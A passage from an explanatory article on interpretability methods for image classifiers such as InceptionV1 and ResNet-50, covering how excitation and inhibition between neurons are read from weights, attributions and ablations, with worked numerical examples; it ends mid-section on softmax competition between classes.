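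Both versions require somebody to tamper with the network, but ordinary networks have a related problem. Geirhos and colleagues took the visualisations for the classes of an unmodified InceptionV1 and fed them back into the network. A good visualisation of the "cat" output should activate roughly the same neurons in each layer as photographs of cats do. Through the first two thirds of the layers, however, the activations for a visualisation resembled those for photographs of its class no more than the activations for photographs of different classes resemble each other. The similarity rose only in the last third. They tested only visualisations of the last layer, so the result may not carry over to neurons in the middle of the network. But it suggests that a synthetic picture can excite a neuron through connections that photographs seldom use, and which therefore don't belong in a diagram.

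They also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which images excite a neuron most and least, and its activation on each, does not guarantee that we can predict its activation on a third image. We may not even be able to tell whether that activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. For example, two neurons might both peak for the same photograph of a car and reach their minimum for the same image of a snout, while only one of them responds to bicycles. Visualisation by minimisation is a useful addition to visualisation by maximisation, but the two together still do not determine what a neuron does.

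The theorem rules out a guarantee, but in practice researchers know more about a neuron than its two extremes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with real images from a dataset. They add that real images can also mislead, since other researchers have manipulated which photographs excite a neuron most.

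## Reading excitation and inhibition from the weights

Patch tests and visualisations show what a neuron responds to, but not which connections produce the response. Anyone with a copy of an artificial network can look up the sign and strength of each connection, while neuroscientists who map a brain's wiring mostly learn only which cells connect. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) remark in *Visualizing Weights* that people who study artificial networks seldom look at this information, although it is readily available to them. Researchers did often print the weights of the first layer, which connect directly to the red, green and blue channels and so can be shown as small pictures. As far as Voss and colleagues knew, nobody before the Circuits project had read meaningful algorithms from the weights between hidden layers.

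The Circuits project was a series of articles in the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021, mostly about InceptionV1. Later researchers have studied other units instead of neurons and changed how they decide which connections matter, but they still start from the project's way of reading weights.

### The procedure

The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four indices: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input neuron and output neuron. Voss and colleagues reduce this array to a form a person can look at.

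1. Choose an output neuron. This leaves one grid of weights for each input neuron.
2. Rank the input neurons by the size of their weights and keep the largest. A common measure of size is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in the grid. It ignores sign, so strong inhibitors rank as high as strong exciters.
3. Draw each remaining grid so that the sign and size of the weight are visible at every position.
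4. Label the neurons at both ends, usually with their feature visualisations.

The analysis relies mostly on the ranking because a curve detector in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer has 6,400 weights, a 5×5 grid for each of the 256 neurons in the previous layer. Voss and colleagues compare reading the weights to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the weights are the instructions and the labels are variable names that the analyst makes up along the way.

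The ranking also assumes that weights from different neurons are comparable, which may not be true in a network with ReLU. The invented car neuron has a weight of 0.8 from wheel and 0.6 from window. If we multiply the wheel neuron's bias and incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, its activation for a wheel rises from 1 to 10 and its weight to the car neuron falls from 0.8 to 0.08, so their product is still 0.8. The network computes the same function, but wheel now ranks below window. The factor has to be positive because ReLU treats negative values differently, so this rescaling can't change a weight's sign. Signs are therefore safer to read from weights than sizes are. Multiplying each weight by the typical activation of its input would fix the ranking, but that requires running images through the network.

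### Curves, dog heads and cars

The curve detectors of mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers one orientation. Their strongest inputs are simpler curve and line detectors, which excite them if the orientations are similar and inhibit them if the orientations are opposite. Olah and colleagues compared the weight grids across the whole family and found that when an input detector's orientation is slightly off, its positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that it matches better. They also found that the whole pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the curve detector.

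This rotation is good evidence for the labels, because the weights would be unlikely to rotate in step with the orientations people had assigned to the neurons if the neurons did not detect curves. Hamblin and colleagues used images to check one of these neurons, channel 379. The images that inhibit it most contain curves of the opposing orientation, as the weights predict. They also found photographs with an exciting curve in one place and an inhibiting curve in another. In these photographs, the negative weights affect the output. The circuit is simple enough that Cammarata, Goh and colleagues could set the weights of an imitation by hand in *Curve Circuits* (2021).

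The dog-head circuit spans four layers, and its pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other before they join. The position grids show details that can't be read from the signs alone. For example, neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side of the neck. In the final step, the excitatory regions for the two directions extend from the centre in different ways, which lets the snouts converge on the same point.

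The inhibition is surprising because a network could detect dog heads without it, by adding up the evidence for eyes, fur and a snout, wherever they appeared. Olah and colleagues note that there are also more direct pathways from the parts of a head to the later detectors, so the two pathways are only part of what drives those detectors.

Many neurons in these later layers respond to several unrelated things, which makes their connections hard to name. Researchers have since returned to InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions. A direction is a weighted mixture of neurons, and it is often easier to name than a single neuron. The weight between a direction *a* in one layer and a direction *b* in the next follows from the ordinary weights:

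weight(a, b) = the sum, over all neurons i in the first layer and j in the second, of a(i) × weight(i, j) × b(j)

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, describes left-facing and right-facing animal features in mixed4b that both feed an animal-face feature in mixed4c. This supports the claim that left-facing and right-facing features join in the dog-head circuit, but Bozoukov does not discuss inhibition between them. In earlier layers, Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found directions in activation space for curves at orientations that no single neuron covers, so the diagram of curve neurons, the best-studied part of the network, was missing nodes.

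The third example is the car neuron in mixed4c. For a car neuron like this, Voss and colleagues drew one picture per position instead of one grid per input. The weights from all input neurons at a given position define a direction, and feature visualisation can generate an image that excites that direction. The upper pictures show windows and the lower ones show wheels.

This view is compact, but it does not cope with a position that responds to several different things. It is also poorly suited to inhibition. The method adjusts an image to raise the weighted sum, so anything with a negative weight is simply absent from the result. For the invented car neuron, the pictures would show wheels and windows and no trace of the snout. (In the real network, the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs, which makes it much harder to follow.)

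### Normalisation, bottlenecks and skip connections

The numbers stored in a model file are not always the weights that matter. Most convolutional networks designed after InceptionV1, including ResNet-50, use batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's pre-activation:

normalised value = scale × (pre-activation − mean) / standard deviation + shift

After training, all four constants are fixed. We can therefore fold them into the layer before and treat the two steps as one:

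folded weight = weight × scale / standard deviation

folded bias = shift + scale × (bias − mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is positive, but training can make the scale negative, and then every connection into the neuron changes sign. Suppose the file lists the car neuron's weights as −0.4 for wheel, −0.3 for window and +0.6 for snout, and the scale divided by the standard deviation is −2. The folded weights are 0.8, 0.6 and −1.2, as in the original example. Someone who skipped this step would report that snouts excite the car neuron and wheels inhibit it. If the normalisation comes after the ReLU, its scale is folded into the outgoing weights instead.

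The original InceptionV1 has no batch normalisation but uses local response normalisation, which divides a neuron's activation by a number that grows with the activity of neighbouring channels. This number depends on the image, so the step cannot be folded into the weights. It also lets one neuron suppress another without a negative weight between them. Gorton found that a widely used copy of InceptionV1 implemented this step slightly differently, which significantly changed the model's behaviour. A diagram drawn from the convolutional weights would not show such a change. Hamblin and colleagues mention that the softmax at the end of a classifier is another source of suppression outside the weights. It turns the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, so raising one class lowers the others.

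Bottlenecks are a more common complication in InceptionV1. To reduce computation, a 1×1 convolution squeezes the input into fewer channels before a 5×5 convolution, from 256 to 32 in mixed3b. The bottleneck neurons collectively carry a lot of information and often respond to many unrelated things, so they would be hard to label in a diagram. The Circuits researchers instead multiplied the two sets of weights and plotted the product, and every grid for the curve detectors was made this way. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the product ignores the ReLU between the two convolutions, so an input that appears to excite a curve detector has no effect through any bottleneck neuron that is off.

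In a residual network such as ResNet-50, a skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so an earlier neuron can affect a later one both directly, along the skip connection, and indirectly, through the block. If the direct weight is +0.5 and the product of the weights through the block is −0.7, the total is −0.2. The skip connection alone would give the wrong sign, and the block alone would exaggerate the inhibition. The number of paths doubles with each block, so ten blocks give 1,024 paths. Adding them up assumes that every block is active, but *Branch Specialization* observes that residual blocks can specialise in different features.

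### Expanded weights

Multiplying weights along a path also works over longer distances. The expanded weight between neurons in non-adjacent layers is the product of the weights along each path, added up over all paths:

expanded weight(a, c) = the sum, over all neurons b between them, of weight(a, b) × weight(b, c)

In a convolutional network, this again gives a grid, because each path also combines two offsets. In practice, Voss and colleagues replace every nonlinear step with the closest linear one and use software to calculate the gradient of the later neuron with respect to the earlier one. The gradient of a linear network is the same for every image, so the calculation doesn't require one. Two negative weights in a row give a positive product. If the weight from snout to car is -1.2 and the weight from car to dog is -0.5, the expanded weight from snout to dog is +0.6.

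The best example from Voss and colleagues is channel 208 of mixed3b, which responds to a colourless patch in the centre of its view. Its five strongest inputs in mixed3a all distinguish black and white from colour. They look so similar that listing them does not make clear what the neuron computes. When Voss and colleagues expanded the weights one layer further back, to conv2d2, they saw that the inputs together respond to the absence of colour in the centre.

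The black-and-white detectors in mixed3a are almost purely inhibitory. Nearly all of their large weights are negative and come from neurons that detect colours, so each detector computes roughly NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...). With two colours and a bias of 1, ReLU(1 − red − blue) is 1 on a grey patch and 0 on a patch that is fully red or fully blue. This is an encoded absence in the sense of Hesse and colleagues. We can read it directly from the weights, whereas a set of grey photographs might suggest many other labels.

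### Combining many inputs into a few factors

Sometimes a neuron has too many large inputs to label individually. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth surface on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background. Most inputs to one of these neurons, channel 110, either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right or do the reverse. If we added up each input's grid of weights, the two halves would largely cancel and a strong connection would look weak.

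The Circuits researchers summarised the inputs with a one-sided non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the weights by a small number of components:

weight(position p, neuron i) ≈ the sum, over the components k, of map k at position p × share of neuron i in component k

The shares cannot be negative, so the sign of the map alone shows whether a component excites or inhibits. Without this restriction, the signs would be arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both the map and the shares leaves their product unchanged. Two components were enough for the high-low frequency detectors. One combines neurons that respond to fine textures and the other combines neurons that respond to smooth ones, and wherever one excites a detector, the other inhibits it. The five neurons that contribute most to the fine-texture component have shares between 0.55 and 0.93, so the component is a mixture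 of several neurons.

InceptionV1's bottleneck forces the weights into a few components, which could have produced this result artificially. The researchers therefore repeated the factorisation on AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a ResNet, including networks without this bottleneck, and again found one fine and one smooth component. But the factorisation loses some connections. For example, channel 181 of conv2d2 detects a contrast between two textures, but the factorisation represents it as an ordinary fine-texture neuron. Its actual weights to one of the detectors mostly fit that role, perhaps with a slight positive bias that the components do not capture.

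Voss and colleagues list three more drawbacks. A component can mix unrelated inputs. It doesn't line up with the nonlinearity, because the network applies ReLU to each neuron and not to the mixture. And if every neuron has its own components, a researcher must convert them back into neurons before assembling a larger diagram. The interpretability company Goodfire works on a related approach, parameter decomposition, which splits the network's weights into components. The components not needed for a given input must be removable in any combination, so they have to match the network's computation as well as its weights.

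### When excitation and inhibition cancel

The high-low frequency detectors feed boundary detectors in the next layer, such as channel 345 of mixed3b, which detects vertical boundaries. This channel receives positive weights from detectors with the fine texture on the left and from detectors with it on the right, because either arrangement suggests that one object ends and another begins. Expanded weights fail in this case.

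Consider only the area to the left of the boundary. Let *h* be the activation there of a neuron that responds to fine texture, and *l* that of a neuron that responds to smooth surfaces. One high-low detector computes ReLU(h − l), its mirror image computes ReLU(l − h), and the boundary detector adds the two:

boundary = ReLU(h − l) + ReLU(l − h)

| Left of the boundary | h | l | ReLU(h − l) | ReLU(l − h) | Boundary | Change in boundary per unit of h |
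|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine texture | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | +1 |
| Smooth surface | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1 |

The expanded weight of *h* is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, which suggests that fine texture has nothing to do with boundaries. The real effect of *h* is +1 or −1, depending on the image, because the two terms add up to |h − l|. The expanded weights instead describe (h − l) + (l − h), which is always 0. (The full detector also has inputs from the right with the opposite signs, so it doesn't respond to a uniform texture.) Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in the real network. Channel 89 of conv2d2 strongly influences the high-low detectors that feed channel 345, but its expanded weights to channel 345 are close to zero.

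The same problem can affect the dog-head circuit, which also joins two pathways that inhibit each other. Suppose each direction inhibits the other half as strongly as it excites its own pathway, and a later neuron adds the results: ReLU(left − 0.5 × right) + ReLU(right − 0.5 × left). The expanded weight of "left" is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. But increasing "left" by 1 raises the sum by 1 when the dog faces left, because the second term is off, and lowers it by 0.5 when the dog faces right, because the first term is off. The expanded weight is correct only when both terms are active, for instance when two dogs face in opposite directions.

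Abel and Ullman use almost the same pair of opposed differences as the basic unit of their network, but keep the two outputs separate. One output is active when the first input is larger and the other when the second is larger, so the sign of the difference is available to later layers. The boundary detector adds the two outputs and loses this information. A diagram that included the two high-low detectors as nodes would show both relations correctly, with fine texture exciting one detector and inhibiting the other. The two relations cancel only when someone removes these intermediate neurons to simplify the diagram.

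A simple precaution is to add up the positive and negative paths separately, as the work on high-low detectors does. For *h*, this gives +1 and −1 instead of 0, so the reader can see that the relation depends on the image, but not which images go with which sign. Voss and colleagues suggest finding the largest gradient of one neuron with respect to the other, calculating the gradient on particular images, or grouping the gradients from many images into a few typical cases. All three account for the nonlinearity that expanded weights leave out.

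### Large weights that do little

A connection can also have a large expanded weight but rarely matter, because the two neurons are seldom active on the same image. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, encountered this problem in vision transformers, image models that use attention to exchange information between patches of an image. They trained a second network, a transcoder, to imitate part of the model's computation using concepts that are active only occasionally. They then calculated a weight between any two concepts by summing the linear paths between them.

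To correct for pairs that rarely occur together, they multiplied each weight by the share of cases in which both concepts are active. They tested the correction on 50 ImageNet classes by fixing each class's ten highest-ranked concepts at their average values and measuring the model's accuracy.

| Model | Unchanged | Ten random concepts | Top ten by weight | Top ten by joint activity | Top ten by both |
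|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The weights alone identified concepts that matter more than random ones, but the combination worked much better in CLIP and the supervised model. For CLIP, the combination lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points, compared with 12 for the weights alone.

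However, this correction doesn't work for finding inhibition. If a snout reliably turns off the car concept, the two concepts are almost never active together, so the corrected weight is close to zero even if the original weight was strongly negative. More effective inhibitors therefore rank lower. Correcting inhibitory weights would require counting the cases in which the later neuron would have been active without the inhibitor, which takes an experiment or at least the values before the nonlinearity.

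Language models have the same problem. *Circuit Insights* (2025) looked at the words with the strongest weights to particular features and reports that many of these connections are meaningful. But for one feature the top words were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which had nothing to do with how the feature behaved. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider such weights a central obstacle to describing a whole model instead of its behaviour on one example. They say avoiding these weights was the main reason they had turned to attributions on individual inputs.

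### The long tail of small weights

Choosing the largest weights also leaves out thousands of small ones. Olah and colleagues could explain the main inputs to the curve detectors, but not the role of many smaller weights. Voss and colleagues likewise say they do not know how much the small weights matter. They suspect it could be a lot, because neurons that respond to several unrelated things may depend on these weights.

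The tail matters more when its weights mostly have the same sign. Suppose 100 inputs each have an activation of 1 and a weight of magnitude 0.02. If all the weights are positive, they add 2 to the pre-activation, more than the 0.8 that a wheel adds to the invented car neuron. If their signs are random, they typically change it by only about 0.2, because the spread of a random sum grows with the square root of the number of terms. Knowing the weights is not enough to tell which case applies, because that also depends on which inputs are active together on real images.

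Dropping the small weights can remove inhibition in particular. Suppose a 5×5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one, with five weights of +1 along the curve and twenty of −0.1 elsewhere. A single clean curve contributes 5. A pattern of fish scales that activates the early detector at every position contributes 5 − 2 = 3, so the later neuron responds more to the clean curve. If we keep only weights above 0.5 in magnitude, both contribute 5 and the difference disappears. The shortened diagram still correctly shows that curves excite the neuron, but it no longer shows why the neuron responds less to a texture full of curves.

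*Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* argues that such inhibitory surroundings make a neuron selective. If inhibition is often spread over many weak connections, a fixed cut-off will make a network look more excitatory than it is. A fairer cut-off would keep enough connections to account for a set share of the positive total and the same share of the negative total.

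Voss and colleagues hoped that sparse networks, in which most weights are exactly zero, would make the problem smaller. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) supports this for language models. Its circuits for simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar training loss, and removing the few neurons in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task. At a given size, sparser models were easier to interpret but less capable, while larger models were both more interpretable and more capable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) interprets weights one at a time, including weights that belong to no known circuit. Both papers are about models trained to be sparse, so they don't show what the thousands of small weights in an ordinary network such as InceptionV1 contribute.

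## Measuring excitation and inhibition on real images

A weight is a rate. It gives the change in the later neuron's pre-activation for each unit of activity in the earlier neuron, but not how active the earlier neuron is on a particular image. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with a model of two investments, x and y:

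capital after ten years = 1.05 × x + 10 × y

Suppose investment x returns $1.05 per dollar and investment y returns $10. Someone who puts $100,000 into x and $1,000 into y gets $105,000 from x and only $10,000 from y. Similarly, a connection's effect depends on both its weight and how active its input is. A snout neuron with a large negative weight has no effect on the car neuron when the photograph contains no snout, while many inputs with small weights may together determine the result. Researchers therefore have to run images through the network to find out which connections mattered.

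### Attribution and ablation

The cheaper of the two main measurements is gradient times activation:

attribution of A to B = activation of A × gradient of B's pre-activation with respect to A

Between adjacent layers, the gradient is the weight. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) used this measure on GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, to estimate how much a detector for floppy ears supported the answer "Labrador retriever". It also traced attributions from one hidden layer to another.

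The other measurement is ablation. Researchers replace A's activation with another value, often zero, and run the rest of the network again:

effect of A on B = B's pre-activation with A unchanged − B's pre-activation with A replaced

When the replacement is zero, a positive result means excitation and a negative one means inhibition. In a convolutional layer, both calculations give a number for every position in the earlier channel, and the channel's total is the sum of these numbers.

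In the photograph of the dog leaning out of the parked car, wheel, window and snout all have an activation of 1, so the car neuron's pre-activation is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

| Neuron set to zero | Its attribution | Pre-activation afterwards | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.1 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0.8 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Window | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Snout | −1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Total excitation is 1.4 and total inhibition is 1.2, a difference of 0.2. Adding the bias of −0.3, which does not come from any earlier neuron, gives the pre-activation of −0.1.

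Attribution and ablation agree exactly on the pre-activation, because a weighted sum changes by the same amount for each unit of input. However, removing the wheel leaves the output at 0, whereas removing the snout raises it to 1.1, so an ablation measured on outputs would miss the wheel. It would also miss the snout if there were a second inhibitor. If the dog's paw were also visible and had a weight of −1.2, the pre-activation would be −1.3. Removing either the snout or the paw would raise the pre-activation to −0.1 and leave the output at 0, although removing both would raise the output to 1.1. Before the ReLU, each still has its full effect of −1.2.

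The sign of an effect also matters, but Hesse and colleagues point out that many attribution methods report only its size. With such a method, the snout in this example would have the highest score of the three, and a reader might take it for the best evidence of a car.

### Tense images

Total excitation and total inhibition distinguish images for which a neuron sends the same output to the next layer. A picture of an empty field gives the car neuron a pre-activation of −0.3, with no excitation and no inhibition. The dog in the car gives −0.1, with 1.4 of excitation and 1.2 of inhibition. The neuron outputs zero for both, but only the second is what Hamblin and colleagues call a tense image. A simple score for tension is the smaller of the two totals, which is 1.2 for the dog in the car and 0 for a dog on grass, where nothing excites the neuron.

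The main case study is the curve detector mixed3b:379. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) had already measured this neuron across a large set of images. Its pre-activation averages about −200, and it fires in 11% of cases. In the other 89%, the ReLU outputs zero, but the pre-activations vary. Those near zero tend to come from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative come from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation.

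*Curve Detectors* also used attributions to check what the neuron responds to. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. Some images labelled as unrelated still activated the neuron. For these, the researchers multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the neuron's weights and generated a picture from the result. Many of the pictures revealed a faint curve that the labelling had missed. The researchers used absolute values so that inhibiting features would appear too, but this means the pictures don't show which features excite the neuron and which inhibit it.

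Hamblin and colleagues keep the sign of an image's attributions by splitting them into positive and negative sets and generating a picture from each, a technique they call attribution inversion. For a tense photograph with two curves, this separates the curve that excites the neuron from the opposing curve that inhibits it.

They extend this to many images with the attribution atlas, which gives an overview of the different ways images excite or inhibit a neuron. An overview based only on the neuron's activation would not distinguish some of these ways. For example, a photograph with only a wheel gives the car neuron an activation of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A photograph with a wheel, a window and a half-hidden snout, to which the snout neuron responds at 0.5, also gives 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.5. The attributions to wheel, window and snout are 0.8, 0 and 0 for the first photograph and 0.8, 0.6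 and −0.6 for the second.

Tension does not prove that the network uses one concept as evidence against another, since superposition can produce the same pattern of attributions.

### Attributions across several layers

Between adjacent layers, the attributions add up to the pre-activation minus the bias. Hamblin and colleagues tested how well the sum matches a neuron's activation when the layers are further apart. It matched well when the attributions came from another hidden layer and poorly when they came from the pixels. Batch normalisation disturbed the match.

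Biases can explain at least part of this. Suppose a street neuron in the next layer computes 2 × car. On a photograph of a car without a dog, the car neuron is at 1.1 and the street neuron at 2.2. The attributions to street are 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for wheel and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for window. Their sum, 2.8, exceeds the street neuron's value by 0.6, which is twice the car neuron's bias with the sign reversed. Longer routes pass through more neurons with their own biases, and batch normalisation adds constants that act as further biases.

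Attributions from pixels were also unreliable in other experiments. Ancona and colleagues set random groups of input values to zero and compared the change in the class score with the sum of those values' attributions. In Inception V3, a later and more complex relative of InceptionV1, gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether the score would rise or fall.

The evidence is more favourable for hidden channels. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, switched off channels of GoogLeNet one at a time on 100 ImageNet images and measured the drop in the score of the predicted class. This drop had a correlation of 0.92 with gradient times activation but only 0.07 with activation alone, so a channel's activity is a very poor guide to its effect. They warn that the test favours gradient times activation, because removing one channel at a time is almost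 the same as calculating a gradient. They also tested only the ten channels that each method ranked highest on an image, which leaves out the weak effects where sign errors are probably most common.

### Gradients at one point and along a path

A gradient describes what happens near the current activations, which can be misleading if the function is flat there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x rises from 0 to 2, the value rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at x = 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, and x gets no credit for a change that it caused alone. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline, such as a black image:

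integrated gradient of input i = (input i − baseline i) × average gradient with respect to i along the straight line from the baseline to the input

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, which gives the correct total of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions always add up to the difference between the value at the input and the value at the baseline, a property called completeness. The method typically needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations, which adds computing time.

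Dhamdhere and colleagues extended the method to hidden neurons with a measure called conductance. It adds up how much changes in a hidden neuron's activation move the output as the image brightens from black to the full photograph. They found that switching off an average of 3.7 high-conductance channels, out of 5,484 in the layers they studied, was enough to change GoogLeNet's answer.

Neither method gives a satisfactory answer for the car neuron's output on the tense photograph. If wheel, window and snout rise together from 0 to 1, the pre-activation rises from −0.3 to −0.1 and stays negative. The gradient of the output is therefore zero throughout, and all three concepts get a score of zero. But concepts need not appear together as an image brightens. If the dark wheel and the window become visible before the snout, the car neuron turns on, then turns off when the snout appears.

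| Order in which the concepts appear | Wheel | Window | Snout | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel, window, snout | 0.5 | 0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| Snout, wheel, window | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row satisfies completeness, because the output is 0 at both ends of the path. Completeness therefore does not show that the individual attributions are informative. Attributing the pre-activation instead gives 0.8, 0.6 and −1.2 for all three orders.

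*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes this dependence on the path as a possible weakness of attribution in general, but not of attribution between adjacent layers, where the relation is essentially linear. For a connection diagram, measuring one layer at a time on the pre-activation and building longer routes from the results is therefore safer than attributing a late neuron directly to an early one. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they compared can predict the effect of removing a group of inputs for every such group unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per input cannot represent how the inputs interact.

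### What to put in place of a neuron

Ablation doesn't depend on a gradient, but its result depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Researchers usually choose zero, the neuron's mean over many images, or its activation on another image picked at random (resampling). Suppose the snout neuron is at 1 on the 20% of images that contain snouts and at 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.2. On the photograph of the dog in the car, the three choices give different results.

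| Replacement for the snout's activation | Pre-activation of the car neuron | Output of the car neuron |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.1 | 0 |
| Zero | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Mean | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Resampled | 0.86 on average | 0.88 on average |

Here all three show that the snout inhibits the car neuron. But on a photograph of a car without a dog, mean ablation gives a positive effect, even though the connection is still inhibitory. Replacing the snout neuron's activation of 0 with its mean of 0.2 lowers the car neuron's pre-activation from 1.1 to 0.86, so the measured effect is +0.24. The effect is positive because the snout neuron is less active on this image than on average, and so inhibits the car neuron less. Zero ablation gives no effect here, because the activation is already 0. Comparing signs across images therefore requires knowing the reference value and whether the neuron's activation was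 above or below it.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) explains why the choice of replacement also affects the measured importance of a component. Ablation deletes information about the image, as intended, but the replacement may also insert misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing. For example, resampling sometimes puts a snout into a photograph that has none and turns the car neuron off. The network then behaves as though it had been given a different image, or a combination that never occurred in training.

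To reduce spoofing, they replace the component with whichever constant harms the model's performance least. On a simple language task in GPT-2-small, the measured loss for the median component was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resampling. Most of the damage in the usual tests therefore came from the replacement values rather than the missing information. These percentages may be quite different for single channels of an image classifier, because the components tested were attention heads and other large parts of a language model.

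Optimal ablation is also less suitable for finding excitation and inhibition than for ranking components, because it measures how much the model's answers change but not in which direction. When a neuron is inactive on most images, as mixed3b:379 is, zero is usually a sensible baseline for determining the sign of its effect. When a neuron is active on nearly every image, setting it to zero puts the network in an unusual state, and a mean or resampled value should be less disruptive.

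A researcher must also decide whether to ablate a neuron or a single connection. Switching off the snout neuron removes its signal from every later neuron. If the snout neuron also excites a dog neuron that inhibits cars in a later layer, the change in the final answer includes both routes. Ablating a connection better matches a single edge in a diagram. Li and Janson describe doing this by changing the value that one later component receives while all the others receive the original.

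### One image or many

A measurement on one image explains the network's behavior on that image, but a connection diagram should hold for many images. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) let the question determine which images to use. A single image shows why the network gave a particular answer, the images of a class show what the network generally uses for that class, and the whole dataset shows which neurons matter overall.

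They tested whether class averages are useful for individual images. In VGG16, an image classifier, they turned off neurons of the first fully connected layer in order of influence and recorded how quickly the class score fell. A ranking averaged over the class worked almost as well as a separate ranking for each image. With pixels, the averaged ranking did much worse, which is unsurprising because a wheel can be anywhere in a photograph. They tested five classes and one late layer, where neurons tend to respond to whole objects or large parts.

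Their measure of influence is the average gradient without the activation, which matters for inhibition. On photographs of cars, the snout neuron's attribution is 0 but its gradient is −1.2, so the gradient reveals an inhibitor that isn't in the picture. The gradient does not show whether the snout neuron is ever active at the same time as the car parts, so the relation may play no role in how the network processes photographs. The attribution becomes nonzero on photographs of dogs, which is why Hesse and colleagues calculate attributions on images of other classes.

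Averages also make rare inhibitors look weak. If a snout appears in 5% of images, its mean attribution to the car neuron is only −0.06, smaller in magnitude than that of a much weaker inhibitor that is always present. It would be better to report both the mean attribution on images where the earlier neuron is active and the share of images where it is active.

Worse, opposite effects can cancel. Suppose a texture neuron contributes +0.8 to a later neuron on half the images and −0.8 on the other half, because its effect depends on where the texture is. The average is 0, as it would be for two neurons with no connection. Effects can also cancel within a single image. If a wheel at the bottom contributes +0.8 and a wheel at the top contributes −0.5, the total for the wheel channel is +0.3, which hides most of the excitation and all of the inhibition. As with expanded weights, the remedy is to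 add up positive and negative contributions separately, in this case before averaging over positions or images.

### Positive and negative contributions in ResNet-50

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, found that this cancellation is common in a real network. They used integrated gradients to calculate how much channels in ResNet-50 contributed to the score of the predicted class on 50,000 ImageNet images. They then added up the positive and negative contributions separately over the positions in each image.

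In the early layers, channels with large positive contributions to the score also tended to have large negative ones. This link weakened in later layers, so a single signed number per channel loses far more information in early layers than in late ones. One proposed explanation is that neighbouring edges and textures are strongly correlated in photographs, and early channels remove this redundancy by contributing with both signs, much as retinal cells do.

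The signs describe each channel's net effect on the final score, and Melander and colleagues stress that they are not the signs of the weights. A channel can lower the score through a positive weight onto an inhibitor. Their results therefore show which channels raise or lower the score, but not which connections between hidden neurons are responsible.

The researchers also looked for groups of channels that act together. They trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild the contributions from a limited number of patterns, then tested the patterns by ablation. For the class "black widow", they removed the 2% of channels that mattered most in the two patterns most closely related to it. The network then largely failed to recognise black widows, while its accuracy on other classes hardly changed. Getting this kind of effect took fewer ablated channels with patterns found from contributions than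 with patterns found from activations.

This is good evidence that contributions identify channels the network depends on. It is weaker evidence about inhibition, because here they kept only channels with a positive total. A comparable test would remove the channels with the most negative contributions and check whether the score rises. They also studied only the score of the predicted class, so a channel that prevents the network from choosing another class may not appear as an inhibitor.

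### Competition between classes

The softmax at the end of a classifier can make classes inhibit each other without any negative weight. It works on a score for each class, called a logit. With two classes,

probability of car = e^(car logit) / (e^(car logit) + e^(dog logit))

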